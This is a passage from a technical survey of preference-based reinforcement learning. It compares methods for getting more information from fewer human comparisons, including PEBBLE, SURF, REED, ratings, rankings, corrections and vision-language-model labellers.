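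The explanations were less reliable in simulation. When the teacher had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first, but the results later got worse. If a person judges only the distance to people, their answers contain no information about how much that distance should matter compared with keeping the cup upright.

Merker and colleagues also tested both ideas in their study of 12 people, who answered ten questions per task. Targeted questions and explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and they worked better together than their separate effects would suggest. Participants found questions with explanations easier to answer but did not consistently prefer them. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the feature in the explanation, and another liked balancing the features without guidance.

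In this study, the researchers told the program which features had been neglected, so it didn't have to infer this from people's demonstrations. When the program made this inference in the simulations, it sometimes classed a well-taught feature as neglected, discarded correct information about it, and had to ask more questions to recover that information.

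## Learning more from each answer

An answer of "left" or "right" carries at most one bit of information, however well a program chooses its questions. The agent can still learn from fewer answers if it gets some of the information from other sources, such as its own experience, earlier tasks, demonstrations or a rough reward function.

### PEBBLE

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, changed the 2017 method in two places. The first is what happens before the first question. An untrained agent moves at random, so its clips are hard to compare and the answers contain little information about good behaviour. PEBBLE therefore lets the agent explore for 10,000 steps without any human input. In this phase, the reward for reaching state $s_t$ is

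$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert,$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest of the states in the agent's memory. If that neighbour is 1 unit away, the reward is 0, and if it is only 0.1 away, the reward is −2.3. The agent thus earns most by reaching states unlike those it has already visited. By the time the person sees any clips, they show a variety of movements that are easier to tell apart.

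The second change concerns old experience. After the exploration phase, the program repeats four steps:

1. It shows the person pairs of clips and records the answers.
2. It fits three reward models to all the answers so far.
3. It goes through every step in the agent's memory and replaces the stored reward with the new prediction.
4. It trains the policy on this memory with SAC, a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses old experience, while the agent collects more.

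Lee and colleagues call step 3 relabelling, although it needs no new labels from the person. It lets the policy learn from old experience without using outdated rewards. The 2017 method learned only from recent experience and needed much more of it. Ibarz and colleagues had already found a similar solution for Atari games, so the exploration phase was the more original of the two changes.

With 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on three simulated walking and running robots. The researchers also tested an updated version of the 2017 method, which uses the PPO algorithm, but even with up to 2,100 labels it didn't match PPO trained on the true reward. Comparing each method with its own algorithm matters because SAC learns from less experience than PPO, which would give PEBBLE an advantage in a direct comparison. On the four-legged robot, relabelling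 greatly improved performance, and exploration improved it further.

PEBBLE also matched SAC on six robot-arm tasks, but some of these took far more labels. Learning to open a drawer took 25,000 labels, which would be about 28 hours of work at four seconds each.

Lee and colleagues then gave the answers themselves. They taught the Hopper a backflip with 50 queries, compared with about 900 in 2017, and a four-legged robot to wave a leg with 200. They used another 200 to fix the gait of the Walker, which had earned top scores under its official reward while using only one leg. As in 2017, the researchers were judging their own robots. The students in the RIME study each gave 100 answers, twice as many as the Hopper's backflip took, and PEBBLE still did clearly worse than RIME. So 50 answers may not be enough when the teacher didn't design the method.

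### Guessing the answers to unlabelled pairs

The agent's memory contains an enormous number of pairs that nobody has compared. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, let the reward model label some of them. If it gives one clip a probability above a threshold $\tau$ of being preferred, the program treats that guess as a label:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}(\text{labelled pairs}) + \lambda\,\text{loss}(\text{guessed pairs with } \hat P > \tau).$$

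Here $\lambda$ sets how much the guesses count, and $\tau$ was 0.99 or 0.999 depending on the task. The predicted probability that one clip is preferred reaches 0.99 only when the predicted total rewards of the two clips differ by at least $\ln 99$, or about 4.6.

SURF also crops the clips. It takes a random shorter piece of the same length from each clip in a pair and keeps the label. This assumes that the person would prefer the same clip if both started a little later or ended a little earlier.

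SURF takes the model's guesses about full clips and uses them to train it on cropped versions of those clips. If the model gives an answer a probability of 99% for the full pair, training on that pair would change the predicted rewards with a strength of only 0.01. If it gives the same answer only 70% for the cropped pair, the strength is 0.3. The guesses therefore mostly teach the model to rate a stretch of behaviour the same way wherever the clip begins and ends.

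On a task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF matched SAC trained on the true reward after 400 labels, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. On the Walker, guessing and cropping each helped, and they worked best together. SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was largest with only 50 or 100 labels.

Guessed labels can reinforce an early mistake. Suppose the Hopper's foot is forward in most of the clips that win the first comparisons. The reward model may learn to favor that position with high confidence and label thousands of pairs accordingly, and the person's later answers then have to outweigh all those guesses. A confidence threshold can't prevent this, because it removes only low-confidence guesses. Park and colleagues found that performance fell when they lowered the threshold to 0.95, but their scripted teacher never made mistakes, so they didn't test what happens when the first labels are wrong. Cropping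 can also introduce errors. If a person preferred a backflip because of its landing, the label no longer fits a cropped clip that ends in mid-air.

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues tried a different way of learning from unlabelled experience on Atari games. The method hardly reduced the number of labels needed and made training less stable. They wondered whether the reward in these games changes too abruptly from one image to the next for such techniques to work.

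### Reward models trained on earlier tasks

A robot arm that opens a door has to do much the same as one that opens a window: reach the handle and move it. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, therefore trained a reward model on comparisons from ten earlier tasks before asking anything about a new one. They used an algorithm called MAML, which looks for parameters $\psi$ that minimise

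$$\sum_i \text{loss}_i\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla \text{loss}_i(\psi)\big),$$

where $\text{loss}_i$ measures how badly the model fits the comparisons from task $i$. The expression in the large brackets is what the parameters become after one small training step on that task, with $\alpha$ as the size of the step. So the algorithm looks for a starting point from which a little training is enough for any of the tasks, and $\psi$ itself needn't be good at any of them. Whenever new answers arrive, the program returns to $\psi$ and retrains on all the answers about the new task. Performance was worse when it simply continued from the latest parameters.

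On six new robot-arm tasks, this method used a twentieth of PEBBLE's labels and succeeded almost every time on nearly all of them. PEBBLE had needed up to 50,000 labels, so this method still needed up to 2,500. It also needed comparisons for the ten earlier tasks, which a program calculated from known reward functions in these experiments. Hejna and Sadigh suggest that if good policies are available for the earlier tasks but reward functions are not, the program could assume that each policy is better at its own task than the others are.

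They also tested the method with human users, using about a hundred answers or fewer. PEBBLE learned nothing useful about closing a window from these answers, whereas the pre-trained model led to much better results. Users also found the pre-trained method's clips of the robot arm easier to compare, probably because the arm started handling objects early on.

A reward model pre-trained on earlier tasks can encourage unnecessary steps in a new one. To close a door, the arm can simply slam into it, but the pre-trained reward model encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first. PEBBLE made real progress on this task. Hejna and Sadigh expect that training a reward model from scratch would work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones.

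In *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (2022), Ren, Liu and colleagues instead pre-trained the policy on earlier tasks and used comparisons to adapt it to a new one. Hejna and Sadigh had decided against this because they thought adapting a policy would take more answers than adapting a reward model.

### Reward models that predict what happens next

Even without earlier tasks, the agent's experience shows what its actions do. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) uses this experience to train part of the reward model. Its method, REED, encodes each state and action as a list of numbers. One part of the network uses the list to predict an encoding of the next state, and another calculates the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers. The person's answers cover only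 a few clips, but the prediction task trains the encoding on every step the agent has taken.

This can replace labels because actions with similar results get similar encodings. If two different pushes of the leg both start the Hopper rotating, an answer about one also changes the predicted reward of the other.

A model can solve the prediction task trivially by encoding every state identically, but the encoding is then useless. One version of REED, which is trained only to bring the predicted encoding close to the actual one, often collapsed in this way on robot-arm tasks, where successive observations look very similar. A contrastive version, which is trained to pick out the true next state from among others, was more robust.

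The paper's abstract says that REED achieved with 50 labels what existing methods achieved with 500. The detailed scores only partly support this. Each score is the agent's reward as a share of what an agent trained on the true reward earned, averaged over training. On the four-legged robot, REED with 50 labels scored at least 0.65, compared with 0.56 for PEBBLE with 500. But REED scored lower than PEBBLE on the Walker (0.66 against 0.74) and the Cheetah (0.70 against 0.86).

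The gain also depends on how varied the agent's experience is. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022), an earlier version of the work, includes tests with the PPO version of the 2017 method. With 50 labels on the Walker, REED raised that method's score only from 0.51 to 0.58, but roughly tripled PEBBLE's.

### Demonstrations at the start

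Ibarz and colleagues calculated that comparisons give only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human work, and used demonstrations to supply more. An expert game tester played a few rounds of each of nine Atari games. The agent first learned to imitate these recordings, so the person was comparing reasonably competent play from the start. The recordings stayed in the agent's memory throughout training.

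In some runs, the program also turned the demonstrations into labels. It paired each of the agent's early clips with a random clip of the expert and labeled the expert's clip as better without asking a human. The first 500 human comparisons, with two clips each, thus produced another 1,000 labels.

Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed for a given level of performance. At the rate of 750 labels per hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed, halving 6,800 labels saves about four and a half hours. The demonstrations lasted 12 to 84 minutes per game. In Qbert, agents with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than agents with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where random play almost never scores, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress.

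However, a mediocre demonstration can hold the agent back. In Enduro, the expert averaged 641 points. Agents without demonstrations reached about 1,600, while those with demonstrations and automatic labels reached only 1,200. In Breakout, the automatic labels hurt performance because the expert never used the best strategy, which is to send the ball through a gap and behind the wall. Ibarz and colleagues tried to fix this by gradually reducing the pressure to imitate the expert. That helped in Enduro but lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed guidance.

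The method is also no help with tasks that nobody can demonstrate, such as the Hopper's backflip.

### Correcting a rough reward function

A person who can't write a good reward function can often write a bad one. For a robot arm, it might be the distance from the hand to the object plus the distance from the object to its target, with a minus sign. Cao and colleagues keep such a rough reward $r^0$ fixed and use the answers to learn a correction $r'$:

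$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s, a, r^0(s,a)\big).$$

The correction lies between −1 and 1 at each step. The rough reward already leads the arm towards the object, so the answers are needed only to correct errors in that reward, and the clips show purposeful behaviour from the beginning.

One could train a reward model on demonstrations and then continue training it on comparisons, instead of learning a separate correction. On the button-pressing task, this succeeded in about 20% of attempts, compared with 100% when the same model was kept fixed and a correction was learned separately. When training switched from demonstrations to comparisons, the gradient of the loss fell almost to zero, so the reward model barely changed after that.

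The standard budget in these tests was 5,000 scripted labels. When Cao and colleagues cut it to 500 by asking five questions at a time instead of 50, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%. Adding a rough reward, written by hand or by a language model, kept the rate at 85% or more. The labels still contributed, since agents trained on the rough rewards alone never exceeded 60% in the two tasks tested.

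Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the rough reward, so that it penalised approaching the goal. The agent still learned to press the button every time, because the correction takes the rough reward as an input and can learn that lower values are better. On a door-unlocking task, though, the agent learned more slowly with the reversed reward than with PEBBLE. The language model's reward function for the Walker had a less obvious error, giving half of the maximum reward for standing still at the right height. The correction learned from comparisons had to outweigh this before the robot would walk, and the robot learned more slowly than with a simple reward for staying upright.

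### Equal budgets

Most of these methods build on PEBBLE, so researchers can compare them using the same number of labels. Metcalf and colleagues included SURF, RUNE and MRN in their tests. RUNE gives the agent a bonus for behaviour on which its reward models disagree, and MRN takes the policy's performance into account when it updates the reward model. The table uses the same scores as before, with the contrastive version of REED and a scripted teacher that never makes mistakes.

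| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN | REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Arm presses a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Arm presses a button | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

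The shortcuts help most when labels are scarce. With 500 labels on the Walker or 10,000 on the button task, SURF was hardly better than PEBBLE. On the Cheetah, SURF scored almost the same with 500 labels as with 50 and fell well behind PEBBLE. Its guesses may have outweighed the real answers, though nobody tested that explanation.

The ranking of methods differs between papers. *SENIOR* (2025) introduces a method that chooses queries and guides exploration together, and compares it with several others on six tasks. After a million steps, RUNE had an average success rate of 60% and MRN 54%, whereas MRN had scored higher than RUNE in the tests by Metcalf and colleagues. QPA, which asks about recent behaviour, averaged 53%, but of these three methods it was the best on one task with 90% and the worst on another with 26%. On a door-locking task, the new method needed only 250 labels to reach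 a success rate near 100%, while the others needed 1,000 or more. In both papers the new method performed best, so a reduction in labels reported in one paper is weak evidence of how a method will perform on someone else's task.

The same number of labels can also take different amounts of work. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares PEBBLE, SURF and QPA with a method based on ratings, and points out that a person must assess two trajectories for each comparison but only one for each rating.

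The methods can be combined, since they draw on different information. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, adding a rough reward improved both SURF and MRN. But combining methods may reduce the number of answers needed by less than their separate reductions suggest. If the reward model has already learned from earlier tasks that handles matter, a rough reward for moving the hand to the handle helps it less.

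### The savings with human answers

The sixfold saving of SURF, the tenfold saving of REED and the twentyfold saving of few-shot learning were all measured with scripted teachers. Some newer tests use less perfect scripts. For example, the scripted teacher in *PB$^2$* (2025) answers at random when two trajectories are almost equally good. Metcalf and colleagues averaged results over four scripted teachers, three of which were imperfect. REED scored 0.68, SURF 0.54 and PEBBLE 0.53, so REED kept its advantage over PEBBLE despite some wrong answers, while SURF had almost no advantage.

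Tests with people are few and small. In the window-opening test by Cao and colleagues, volunteers gave 400 answers, which takes less than half an hour at four seconds each. With a rough reward based only on the distance from the hand to the object, the agent learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE. This is encouraging, but showing the official rewards on the screen may have made the volunteers' answers more consistent.

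Hejna and Sadigh had to change their procedure for human users because people often saw no difference between the two sequences in the pairs that the reward models disagreed on most. They let users skip questions and added more random pairs. A method that relies on very few answers is also more sensitive to each mistake.

Ibarz and colleagues came closest to measuring how far the number of labels could be cut, because they trained agents with either 3,400 or 6,800 human labels. In Pong, 1,133 scripted labels, the smallest number tested, were enough. With human labels, however, the agent played significantly better with 6,800 than with 3,400, so the scripted results overstated how far the number of human labels could be reduced.

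Several of the shortcuts also replace some of the answering with setup work. Someone has to play the game well, collect comparisons for ten earlier tasks, or write and check a rough reward. This is worthwhile if the preparation can be reused for many tasks or users, but for a single backflip it could easily take longer than the hour of comparisons it replaces. Exploration, relabelling and predicting the next state need only computation, so they are the easiest to adopt.

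## Asking a different question

In every method so far, the person chooses the better of two clips or trajectories. A person can also give a rating, a ranking, a reason or a correction. The table shows the most information the program could get from one answer, if all possible answers were equally likely and the person made no mistakes.

| Question | Clips to watch | Most one answer can tell |
|---|---|---|
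| Which of two clips is better? | 2 | 1 bit |
| Is this clip good or bad? | 1 | 1 bit |
| How good is this clip, on a five-point scale? | 1 | 2.3 bits |
| How much better is one clip than the other, on a scale of 100 points? | 2 | 6.6 bits |
| How do you rank these five clips? | 5 | 6.9 bits |
| Which clip is better, and which of the 50 steps in each one mattered? | 2 | 101 bits |

Real answers give the program much less information than this, because nobody can judge a preference to the nearest hundredth. The more informative questions also take longer to answer, and researchers have measured the extra time for only some of them.

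### Ratings

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested ratings against comparisons with 20 people who were unfamiliar with the simulated robots they were teaching. Each person taught one robot twice, spending 30 minutes on each format in random order. When rating, they only had to say whether a clip was good or bad. They gave 14.0 ratings a minute, but 8.7 comparisons. For the Cheetah robot, a comparison took at least twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar.

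With the same amount of human time, ratings trained the Cheetah and the Swimmer about as well as comparisons did, or better, and the Hopper learned a backflip with both methods. Participants found comparing more demanding and discouraging than rating, though they liked the two formats equally.

The difference in speed may not hold elsewhere. These participants took 6.9 seconds per comparison, while the contractors in 2017 took 3 to 5. At four seconds each, a person makes 15 comparisons a minute, which is faster than the participants in this study gave ratings.

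To learn from ratings, the program adds up the predicted rewards in each clip and rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Let $\tilde R$ be a clip's rescaled total. Each rating $i$ covers a range of totals from $B_i$ to $B_{i+1}$, and the program sets these boundaries so that each range contains as many clips as the person gave that rating. The predicted probability of rating $i$ is then proportional to

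$$e^{-k(\tilde R - B_i)(\tilde R - B_{i+1})},$$

where a larger $k$ means that the person makes fewer mistakes. If there are only two ratings, with a boundary $B$ between them, the formula simplifies to

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\tilde R - B)}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the boundary in place of the second clip. Rating a clip good or bad therefore means comparing it with an imaginary borderline clip, which the person has to keep in mind. Like scores, that borderline can shift when the person tires or the agent improves, and the same behaviour then gets contradictory labels.

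Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons in 2017 because people were more consistent with them than with scores. The new study doesn't contradict this, because it measured speed and the agents' performance but not consistency, which White and colleagues name as an open problem. Two categories may also be easier to apply consistently than a fine scale. An experiment could settle the question by showing people some of the same clips and pairs again later in the session and counting how often they changed their answers.

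Such an experiment would also show whether speed makes up for any loss of consistency. Suppose that 5% of comparisons are wrong and that half of all clips are good. At the speeds in this study, ratings would give more information per minute than comparisons as long as fewer than about 13% of the ratings were wrong.

But the clips are rarely split evenly between good and bad. If only one in twenty is good, as might happen early in training, a good-or-bad rating carries 0.29 bits on average, even if the rater makes no mistakes. Comparing two falls can still show which was closer to a backflip. Late in training, most clips may be good, and a program can't learn which of two good clips is better if both get the same rating. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings and using comparisons to refine the result.

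Finer rating scales help up to a point. One of the researchers trained the Cheetah using scales of two to eight categories, and three to seven worked better than two or eight. With scripted ratings, more categories helped the Walker but hurt a four-legged robot.

Ratings also let people say that two clips are both bad, which comparisons don't. But this method uses only part of that information, because its rescaling removes any constant added to the reward of every step. Ratings, like comparisons, therefore don't determine whether a step's reward should be positive or negative.

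### Rankings built from comparisons

Ranking five clips yields up to 6.9 bits, while comparing the same number of clips in separate pairs yields at most 2.5. A common formula for rankings treats them as a series of choices, first of the best clip and then of the best among the rest:

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)}+e^{\hat R(B)}+e^{\hat R(C)}} \times \frac{e^{\hat R(B)}}{e^{\hat R(B)}+e^{\hat R(C)}}.$$

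Ranking is difficult because the person has to keep all the clips in mind. Wirth and colleagues doubted in 2017 whether people could supply the extra information reliably. Theory didn't clearly favour rankings either. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) note that the guarantees in earlier work on rankings and multiple comparisons did not improve with richer feedback, and sometimes got worse.

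A program can instead build the ranking itself from ordinary comparisons, because it can infer some comparisons from others without asking another question. In *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Hwang, Lee and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. One compares each new clip with the previous one and yields 1.39 pairs per answer on average. The other compares each new clip with the best so far, as Akrour and colleagues had done with trajectories, and yields almost two pairs per answer.

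The figure of two is easy to derive. If the clips come in random order, the $n$-th clip is the best so far with probability $1/n$. In that case it also beats all $n-1$ earlier clips. Otherwise it loses to the best so far, and the program learns about only one pair. The expected number of pairs from that answer is

$$\frac{1}{n}(n-1) + \frac{n-1}{n}\times 1 = 2 - \frac{2}{n}.$$

With 1,000 scripted answers, a four-legged robot scored 354 when every pair of clips was new, 480 when each clip was compared with the previous one, and 729 when each was compared with the best so far. Hwang and colleagues also tested the methods with 35 people. Five of them trained the Cheetah from scratch with 200 answers, and comparing each clip with the best so far produced rewards 48% higher than using separate pairs. The others adjusted agents that had already learned from scripted answers. On a five-point scale,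 participants rated their satisfaction at 3.93 for comparing with the best so far and 2.20 for separate pairs. They found it convenient to compare each clip with their favourite.

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) builds a full ranking by comparing each new clip with the middle clip of the range where it could belong, which halves the range each time. Suppose the list has 15 clips, numbered from worst to best, and the new clip belongs between the 10th and the 11th. The person finds it better than the 8th, worse than the 12th, better than the 10th and worse than the 11th. These four answers establish how the new clip compares with all 15.

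The four answers still carry at most four bits, and the other 11 comparisons follow from them and the existing order. These extra comparisons help because the reward model is trained on each clip's comparisons with many others and has to place them all on one scale. If it is trained only on separate pairs, most clips are compared just once.

In their experiments, each answer yielded 11.3 pairs on average, mostly because of ties. When the scripted teacher called two clips equal, the program put the new clip in the same group and stopped asking about it. A list built from 100 answers contained about 47 clips in roughly nine groups. Without ties, 100 answers would rank only about 26 clips and yield just over three pairs per answer. Yet agents did better when the teacher called fewer ties, so the number of implied pairs is a poor measure of how useful the answers are.

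### How one wrong answer spreads

The damage depends on when the mistake happens. If the person gets only the last of the four answers wrong, the new clip ends up one place too high, and just one of the 15 comparisons is wrong.

An early mistake can do much more harm. Suppose the new clip is better than all 15, but the person wrongly says it is worse than the 8th. Even if the next three answers are correct, the clip ends up between the 7th and the 8th, and eight of its 15 comparisons are wrong. The search for the next clip's place may then start at this misplaced clip, which is now in the middle of the list. If the next clip is the second best of all, the person will correctly say it is worse than the misplaced one, and the program will put it in the lower half too. Four correct answers will then produce eight more wrong comparisons. If 5% of answers are wrong, almost one clip in five will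 have at least one mistake among its four answers.

Even so, when Choi and colleagues made up to 30% of the answers wrong in simulations, success rates fell less with ranked lists than with separate pairs. On a lever-pulling task, ranked lists with 30% wrong answers still did better than separate pairs with none. This is probably because most comparisons involving a clip remain correct even when the clip is a few places off in the ranking.

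Part of the method's advantage comes from a second change, unrelated to rankings. In the usual formula, the predicted probability depends on the difference between two clips' total rewards. Choi and colleagues replaced this with the ratio $\hat R(\sigma^1)/(\hat R(\sigma^1)+\hat R(\sigma^2))$, where all rewards are positive. To predict an answer with 90% probability, the model must then assign the better clip nine times the total reward of the other, which exaggerates differences among good clips. The table shows success rates with 500 scripted answers on three robot-arm tasks.

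| Task | Separate pairs, usual formula | Ranked lists, usual formula | Separate pairs, ratio | Ranked lists, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box | 10% | 23% | 11% | 52% |
| Turn a dial | 50% | 66% | 77% | 79% |
| Pull a lever | 51% | 58% | 70% | 96% |

On the dial task, the ratio accounts for almost the whole improvement. On the box task, neither change did much by itself.

The test with human answers was very small. One of the researchers gave 200 answers per method on a button-pressing task. With the ratio formula, the success rate was 91% for ranked lists and 43% for separate pairs. The difference is large, but it comes from one task and one person who knew the method.

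### How much better, and why

A person can also say how strongly they prefer one clip to the other. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the person answers with a number between 0 and 1, which replaces the plain preference in the cross-entropy loss. If the person rates clip 1 at 0.8, the loss is lowest when clip 1's predicted total is higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4. With a plain preference for clip 1, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so the label doesn't show how large the difference should be.

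Agents trained on answers given as positions on a scale earned higher rewards on simulated robots than agents trained on single-keypress answers. A second program, trained on the early answers, predicted some of the later ones, which reduced the number of human answers needed by up to 30%. But a position on a scale and a keypress each count as one answer, although choosing between 0.7 and 0.8 probably takes longer than pressing a key.

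The scripted teacher in the same work also doesn't measure strength of preference, because its answer depends only on which clip is better and that clip's total reward. If that total is 90% of the way up the usual range, the answer is 0.95 even when the other clip is almost as good, and if it is only 30% of the way up, the answer is 0.65 even when the other clip is terrible. Real people might likewise use the scale to express how good the better clip is, or how sure they are, instead of how much better it is.

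Marking the steps that decided the choice addresses the credit assignment problem directly. A plain comparison pushes up the predicted reward of every step in the preferred clip equally. *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) lets the person mark the important steps in both clips. The program measures how sensitive the predicted reward at each step is to small changes in the agent's observation and action. It then trains the reward model to be most sensitive at the marked steps, with an added penalty to keep the number of highly sensitive steps small. A mark therefore identifies a step as important without indicating whether it was good or bad.

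Karalus tested this on three simulated robots with 700 comparisons each. Agents learned faster on average with the marks, and agents without them eventually reached the same reward. When the teacher made no mistakes, the improvement was conclusive only for the Hopper. The marks came from a program that analysed an already trained policy, so they contained knowledge of the task that a person might not have. Karalus acknowledges that marking steps takes more mental effort than only comparing sequences, but did not measure how much.

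### Comparing named features

A person might also explain a preference by naming the features that mattered, as in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024). In the study by Merker and colleagues, by contrast, the program told the person which features to watch.

Their example is choosing mushrooms that differ in six features, such as colour, smell and weight. The person says which of two mushrooms is better, then which has the better colour, the better smell and so on, and finally which features mattered. The program treats the features the person leaves out as making no difference, so it can swap them between the two mushrooms and keep the same preference. If only smell mattered, swapping some or all of the other five features can produce up to 31 additional comparisons from one answer.

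This assumption could easily be wrong. A person comparing two equally heavy mushrooms has no reason to mention weight, even if they care about it. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by swapping only the values that occur in the pair, so swapping the weights of two equally heavy mushrooms changes nothing.

The full set of questions led to accurate rewards after fewer pairs, especially when only one or a few features mattered. Peng and colleagues also measured the effort each of the three formats took, with 12 people per format. People who compared every feature took significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms, and found the work more frustrating. People who compared every feature and also described the important ones did not take significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms. This is odd, since their task included everything the slower group did. With such small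 groups, the result is weak evidence that the descriptions take no extra effort.

The participants were also given the rule for calculating how tasty a mushroom was, so the experiment tested how well people can communicate known preferences. Unlike a sequence of actions, a mushroom has no time steps. To use this method for a backflip, someone would first have to list features such as height and rotation, which brings back part of the work of writing a reward function.

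### Correcting the trajectory

Instead of choosing between two trajectories, a person can improve one. Jain and others used such corrections, known as coactive feedback, to teach robot arms in 2013. The robot proposes a trajectory, and the person changes part of it, for example by moving one point on the path. The result doesn't have to be the best possible trajectory, only better than the proposed one. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the program updates the weights by

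$$w \leftarrow w + \phi(\text{corrected}) - \phi(\text{proposed}),$$

where $\phi$ lists the features of a trajectory. Suppose a robot carries a cup of coffee over a laptop for 80% of its path, and the person moves one point so that this falls to 30%. If nothing else changes, the weight on being above the laptop falls by 0.5 and the others stay the same.

A correction includes a comparison, because the person prefers the corrected trajectory to the proposed one, and it also provides the better movement. Since the two trajectories may differ in only one respect, the reason for the preference is also clearer.

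But a person giving corrections has to know what to change and be able to change it. Corrections would be of little use for a backflip, because changing the Hopper's position in mid-air may be physically impossible. Wirth and colleagues point out that the method also needs a list of features that describe the trajectory.

### Helping people compare

A better interface can improve the answers without changing the question. The *FARPLS* team first watched 12 people compare videos of a robot arm moving cans. Many had trouble settling on criteria. One participant at first penalised the robot for knocking over a can, assuming it couldn't pick the can up afterwards, but changed their mind after seeing that it could.

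The team's system therefore groups the trajectories by features such as speed, collisions and path length, and starts with pairs from groups the person hasn't seen. It also provides buttons for jumping to important moments, such as a collision, and charts that show how unusual a trajectory is. It occasionally repeats an earlier pair and suggests taking a break if the person's answer has changed.

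In the main study, 42 people each compared 105 different pairs, half of them with the system and half with a plain interface. They also judged ten of the pairs a second time.

| | Plain interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a repeated pair | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes |
| Mental challenge (1 to 7) | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Boredom (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.2 |

The difference in mental challenge could easily be chance, but the other three differences were statistically significant.

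The extra consistency from FARPLS is most valuable when there are few trajectories to compare, because both interfaces provide about the same amount of information per minute. If people's mistakes on the two occasions are independent and there are no ties, agreement of 79% with the plain interface means that about 12% of answers are wrong, and agreement of 89% with FARPLS means about 6%. Each answer then provides about 0.47 bits with the plain interface and 0.68 bits with FARPLS. Since FARPLS takes 39% longer, both rates are about 2.5 bits per minute.

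The two groups also saw different selections of pairs, so some of the added consistency may come from easier questions. And consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate. A chart that draws attention to path length every time a pair appears may lead people to give the same answer twice, even if they care more about how gently the robot handles the can.

FARPLS uses its groups only to choose and order the pairs. An interface could also show two whole groups and ask which is better. For groups of ten clips each, one answer would imply 100 comparisons, but they would all be right only if every clip in the preferred group were better than every clip in the other. A program that groups backflips by height and rotation might put clean landings and falls together, and a person who cares about the landing could not give a useful answer about that group.

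## Letting a model answer in place of the person

In every method so far, either a person answers the questions or a script calculates the answers from a known reward function. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, can answer the questions instead, using a written description of the goal. A person then writes one sentence per task instead of giving hundreds or thousands of answers.

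### RL-VLM-F, step by step

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, built such a system on top of PEBBLE. The program stores a camera image of every step the agent takes. On the robot-arm tasks, it then does the following after every 4,000 steps:

1. It draws 40 pairs of images at random from the store.
2. It sends each pair to the model with three questions: what the first image shows, what the second shows, and whether they differ in terms of achieving the goal, such as "to open the drawer".
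3. It sends the model's written reply back with a second prompt, which asks for a single number. The number is 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if the reply is unsure or finds no difference.
4. It discards the pairs marked −1, fits the reward models to the other labels with the usual cross-entropy loss, and recalculates the rewards in the agent's memory.

Asking for the analysis and the number in a single prompt gave worse results on three of four tasks. Asking for a score between 0 and 1 for one image gave worse results on all seven tasks. In the drawer task, the model probably scored most images at 0, so the reward model learned to predict 0 everywhere. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) also reports that a model's comparisons of robot behaviour match people's judgments better than its scores do.

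Wang and colleagues checked the model's answers against the true progress of each task. On every task, more answers were right than wrong, and accuracy generally rose with the difference in progress between the two images. On six of the seven tasks, all but folding a cloth, agents trained on the model's answers did as well as agents trained on labels from the true reward, or better. For sweeping a cube into a hole, the model's labels worked better than labels from the true reward, perhaps because the true reward also gave the robot credit for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

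The researchers made these tasks easier to judge by starting the gripper near the object, adjusting the camera, and making the robot arm invisible in the images. The method also compares single images, so it suits goals that one image can show. An image of the Hopper upside down doesn't show which way it is rotating.

### Comparing text messages in a game

A language model that can't process images can still compare behaviours described in text. In the dungeon game NetHack, 10% to 20% of screens include a short message, such as "The door opens." In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had the language model Llama 2 compare pairs of these messages from recorded games. Llama 2 could also answer "neither", which the program treated as a tie. An agent trained only on the reward derived from these comparisons achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself.

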